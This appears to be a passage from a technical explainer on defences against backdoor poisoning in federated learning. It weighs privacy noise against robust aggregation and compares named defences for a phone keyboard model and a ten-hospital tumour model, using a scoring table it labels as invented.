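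### Later work that weakens the conflict

Clients that share secrets with each other can protect their privacy with less noise. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025), each pair of clients uses a shared secret to add noise that cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation. Each client also adds a little noise of its own, which does not cancel. The server receives noisy individual updates and gradually reduces the weight of those that stand out in the direction of greatest variation. The paper proves that accuracy comes close to what a trusted server would allow when few clients are malicious, even if those clients pass their secrets to the server. The tests used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

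With a trusted server, the conflict is milder still. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved a lower limit on the error for client-level privacy in this case:

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 \;+\; \Bigl(1+\frac{f}{n}\Bigr)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,(n-f)^2}$$

The privacy term is about 3% larger when 1% of clients are malicious than when none are, and nearly twice as large when two of ten hospitals are. The number of clients affects it far more. With no attackers and everything else equal, the term is about 420,000 times as large for ten hospitals as for 6,500 phones. Larger hospital datasets do not reduce the term, because client-level privacy treats each hospital's whole dataset as one item.

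Noise that is sufficient to protect privacy under averaging may be too little for a robust rule. If 100 clients send updates of length 1 at most, replacing one client changes the average by no more than 0.02. Krum picks a single update, so replacing one client might change its output by as much as 2, and it would need 100 times as much noise for the same privacy. Xiang and colleagues reduce how much one client can change the result by blending each client's message with the server's previous result before combining the messages.

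Other theoretical results are mixed. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) gives an algorithm whose guarantees no longer require a limit on the size of honest gradients. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) still finds an unavoidable conflict when clients add the noise locally.

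### Three ways to weigh the requirements

Since no defence is best at everything, an operator needs a rule for choosing. Here are four imaginary defences with invented scores out of ten:

| Defence | Detection | Privacy | Usefulness | Equal weights | Privacy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 23 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 | 26 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 5 | 19 | 28 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 23 |

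A weighted score adds up a defence's scores for detection, privacy and usefulness. Defence A ranks first with equal weights, and C ranks first if privacy counts double. The weights are hard to justify, and a high detection score can make up for privacy too weak for any hospital to accept.

Fixed minimums prevent this. If every score must be at least 5, A is excluded, and B has the best detection of the remaining defences. However, a small difference in a score near the minimum can decide whether a defence qualifies. Only B meets a minimum of 6, and no defence meets a minimum of 7.

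The most cautious rule removes a defence only if another is at least as good on detection, privacy and usefulness, and better on at least one of them. This removes D, because B is equally useful and better on detection and privacy. The rule does not require weighting the three criteria, but it rarely leaves a single defence, and here it leaves A, B and C.

The rules work best in sequence. An operator can set minimums for whatever the law or a promise to users requires, drop any option that another one beats, and use weights only to choose among the rest. Each minimum should be compared with what the evidence supports rather than with the published figure. For example, BaFFLe's perfect score in ten attempts is compatible with missing one attack in four, so that result is not enough to meet a minimum detection rate of 95%.

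### A keyboard model and a tumour model

Suppose one operator trains a keyboard model on millions of phones, using 6,500 of them in each round, and another runs a consortium of ten hospitals that train a model to recognise tumours. The first minimum requirement for both is that nobody running the server may read an individual update.

| Defence | Meets the first minimum? | Evidence against backdoors | Keyboard | Tumour model |
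|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | Yes | Good for occasional attacks | No: nearly every round may contain an attacker | Only as an alarm |
| FLAME, one server | No | Mixed | No | No |
| FLAME, two servers | Yes | Mixed | No: far too slow | Fast enough, but unreliable |
| FedMAST | No | Good in its designers' tests | No | No |
| FLiPD | Yes | None yet | No | No |
| MUDGUARD | Yes | Good in its designers' tests | No: produces several models | Possible |
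| CrowdGuard | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Very good in its designers' tests | No: phones lack the hardware | Possible |
| Size limits with proofs | Yes | Stops greatly enlarged updates | Possible | Weak: one hospital is a tenth of the average |
| Central differential privacy | Only with protected hardware or cryptography | Good in small tests | Possible | No: too much noise |

For the keyboard, the two possible defences can be combined because both limit the size of updates. The phones could prove that their updates are within the limit, secure aggregation could add them up, and the system could add noise before anyone sees the total. If 1% of the phones are malicious, they can move the average by at most 1% of the limit per round. These shifts can still add up over 3,000 rounds if honest phones' updates don't counteract them. The formal guarantee does not help, because it weakens too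 much beyond a handful of attackers. The case for combining the defences therefore depends on experiments like those of Sun and colleagues, which used far fewer clients than a real keyboard has.

The operator would also give up detection entirely. That seems acceptable for a keyboard, where identifying one bad phone achieves little and a typical backdoor would make the keyboard suggest a restaurant. A weighted score could easily lead to a different choice, because a defence that detects nothing scores zero on detection. FLAME on one server might then score highest, even though the server reads everybody's updates.

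Google's newer system uses protected hardware as a trusted server, so a filter inside it could examine each phone's contribution before the program adds any noise. The operator would still have to show that the filter works on poisoned examples.

The hospitals can't rely on dilution. Client-level noise reduces accuracy too much with only ten members, as Naseri and colleagues found when ten participants trained a model to classify faces. With a privacy budget of 4.7, main task accuracy was only 57%. A budget of 8.1 raised it to 83%, but an attacker could still infer a property of a participant's data 85% of the time, compared with 87% without protection. Record-level noise reduces accuracy much less because each hospital has many records. However, Xiang and colleagues warn that a specialised hospital's records resemble one another, so protecting each one separately may not hide what the hospital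 treats.

The consortium also needs a minimum for rare tumours, since overall accuracy can hide a failure there. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a study aimed at banks and hospitals, reports both accuracy and the F1 score for the rarer class, which is high only if the model finds most of the rare cases and raises few false alarms:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 score, rarer class |
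|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 84% | 0.72 |
| Plain averaging, attack | 68% | 0.03 |
| Robust averaging, attack | 77% | 0.39 |
| Robust averaging with privacy noise, attack | 65% | 0.12 |

The combined method kept only about a quarter of robust averaging's gain in F1 score and had lower accuracy than plain averaging under attack. These results don't support the study's conclusion that the method keeps most of the benefit of robust averaging. The advantage of robust averaging narrowed once the privacy budget fell below about 10. The study attributes this to noise scrambling the order of the values, which its trimmed mean depends on.

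That leaves MUDGUARD and CrowdGuard, and the choice between them depends on what else the hospitals require. If they must know which member sent a poisoned update, CrowdGuard is better because it judges each model separately. MUDGUARD only sorts the members into groups, and a hospital in a group by itself may be an attacker or may just have unusual patients. If no hospital's update may ever reach another hospital's machine, they can't use CrowdGuard.

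If the hospitals insist on both, no defence in the table qualifies. The consortium would then have to relax one of the minimums, or use BaFFLe to detect poisoning and rely on contracts and audits to identify who was responsible. In either case, it should add any noise for the released model after filtering, inside the protected hardware or the joint computation. Otherwise it would recreate the conditions in which FLAME and DeepSight failed.
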